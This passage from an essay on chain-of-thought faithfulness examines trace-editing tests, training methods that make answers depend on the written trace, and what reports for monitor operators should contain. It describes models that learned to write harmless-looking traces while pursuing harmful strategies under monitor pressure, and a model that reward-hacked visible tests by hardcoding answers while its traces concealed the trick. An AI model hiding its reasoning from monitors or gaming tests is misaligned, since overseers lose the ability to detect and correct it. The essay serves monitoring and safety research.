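The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues against distrusting traces in general because of tests that alter them. It imagines a machine that takes control of a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and lets go just before they name the language of Paris. If the person says "French", they contradict what the machine made them say, but they aren't hiding their reasons. Similarly, a model that answers 22 after someone changes 24 eggs to 34 in its trace may simply be correcting the inserted error. A low flip-to-target rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that the model's ordinary traces are misleading.

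The essay also points out that people leave out many of the factors behind their decisions. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a complete record, but it doesn't help a monitor. If the assistant deleted the folder because of a planted instruction and its reasoning omits this, the monitor could miss the cause.

Its best argument for reading traces is that a long chain of dependent steps forces a model to write down results, as in Xin's experiment with lettered boxes. A harmful plan that needed similar calculations would probably leave evidence in the trace, though the model could write it in a form that readers misunderstand. The argument is weaker for models that benefit from meaningless filler.

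This argument gives a monitor much more reason to expect intermediate results in a trace than admissions of intent. A model may have to write down a number it will need later, but it doesn't have to write down why it wants the number. Simple actions, such as deleting a folder, may need no written reasoning at all.

Korbak and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that gives one reason to think it fragile. Part of the reward during training depended on a monitor's verdict on the trace, and the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out harmful strategies. According to the essay, misleading traces are also likely when training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. A score from before such training may be a poor guide to the model afterwards.

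### Training answers to depend on the trace

Developers could instead train models so that their answers depend more on what they write. The training that made models more responsive to logical edits on HotpotQA uses typed edits directly. It changes part of a trace, such as a plus sign, and compares the model's predictions for the answer before and after. Training then minimises

loss = ordinary loss − λ × KL(predictions with the original trace ‖ predictions with the edited trace)

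where λ sets how strongly the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the model does better when the edit shifts its predictions.

The formula rewards any change in the answer, including a wrong one. If "24 − 2" becomes "24 + 2", a model that answers 7 can score as well as one that answers 26. The formula also discourages a model from noticing the wrong sign and answering 22. A developer who wants both dependence and error correction would need to measure the flip-to-target rate and accuracy on damaged traces, as well as ordinary accuracy. Success with plus and minus signs wouldn't show that the model had become more responsive to names or directions, so those would need separate tests, preferably with kinds of edit that the training did not use.

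Jia and colleagues use reinforcement learning without editing the traces. The model writes several responses, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. Ordinarily, this can strengthen the model's tendency to answer directly from the prompt instead of using the trace. Their four methods change how the model learns from the responses and rewards but leave both unchanged.

| Method | Change while the model learns from a response |
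|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt, but learning doesn't strengthen that link |
| CoT gradient | Only the words of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights |
| FACT | Disruptive changes to the model's representation of the prompt make the prompt less dependable |

They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included them in its traces. All four methods made the guesses appear in the traces much more often. With CoT gradient, the model also solved substantially more of the problems with wrong guesses.

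The researchers then changed the guess, either in the prompt or in the trace, by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. They measured how far each change shifted the model's predictions and combined the two shifts:

(shift from trace − shift from prompt) / (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

A positive score means the number in the trace had more influence than the one in the prompt. With ordinary training the score became increasingly negative, while with the first three methods in the table it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved the score less consistently. This is direct evidence that these training methods can make a written number matter more, but the test changed only numbers.

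The code-repair experiments suggest how the results might differ for other content. Gemma 3 4B had to fix faulty programs and was rewarded based on tests it could see. It learned to pass them by listing the expected answers, and it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed this trick. They revealed it much more often with every method except gradient mask, and a 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

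In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, however, the more revealing traces contain the list of answers as code, introduced as a "corrected version" of the program, and don't state an intention to cheat. A monitor that reads code would catch the trick, but one that looks for stated intentions might miss it. The gain in transparency may therefore be real for code but small for stated intentions.

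The arithmetic measure has a similar weakness. It counts a guess as mentioned if its value appears anywhere in the trace. If a model follows the guess and writes down its final answer, the guess counts as mentioned even when the trace doesn't show where the number came from.

The benefits did carry over to one situation absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT gradient did not reduce how often the model followed the hints, but about 90% of the traces that followed one contained the hint's value. With ordinary training, both this rate and the rate of explicitly acknowledging the hint fell as training went on. Accuracy without hints was about the same for both methods.

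The main drawbacks are practical. The two masks don't work with the efficient attention software developers normally use, and they required too much computation for the Qwen experiment. CoT gradient and FACT scale better but complicate training. None of the methods reliably removed the shortcuts, so a monitor would still have to catch the cheating. Jia and colleagues also have not shown that their methods make names, relations, negations or plans more dependable.

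### What to report for each attribute

A report on one attribute should give enough detail for an overseer to judge whether the result applies to their system. The example below completes the invented direction test from Ana's fence-post question. The figures for the edit and the rewording are repeated from before, and the others are newly invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 100 fence-post questions with one trace each. The model answered 92 correctly before any edit, and the analysis keeps all 100. |
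| Edit | Swap "east" and "west" wherever the trace gives the direction of Ana's walk. Delete everything after the edited sentence and let the model continue. |
| Controls | A harmless rewording changed 6 answers. Changing the direction in the question, before the model wrote a trace, changed 94. |
| Recoverability | The question states the direction. With the question hidden after the model had written its trace, the edit produced the implied answer in 81 cases instead of 25. |
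| Uncertainty | Flip-to-target rate 25% (95% interval 18 to 34). Sensitivity 22 points (13 to 31). Two people sorted the 72 unchanged answers into 50 silent bypasses and 22 self-corrections, and disagreed on 5. |

The hidden-question comparison in the entry on recoverability suggests that the model can usually use directions written in its trace, but tends to follow the direction in the question when both are available. An overseer who wants to correct the model by editing its trace would therefore need to correct the question too.

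A report for people who run monitors should also give three rates from unedited traces: how often the written content matches the action, how often the trace discloses a known influence, and how often the monitor detects a real problem or raises a false alarm. Each rate needs its own uncertainty interval and number of cases. For the file assistant, the first rate would be the share of deletions in which it deleted the folder named in the trace.
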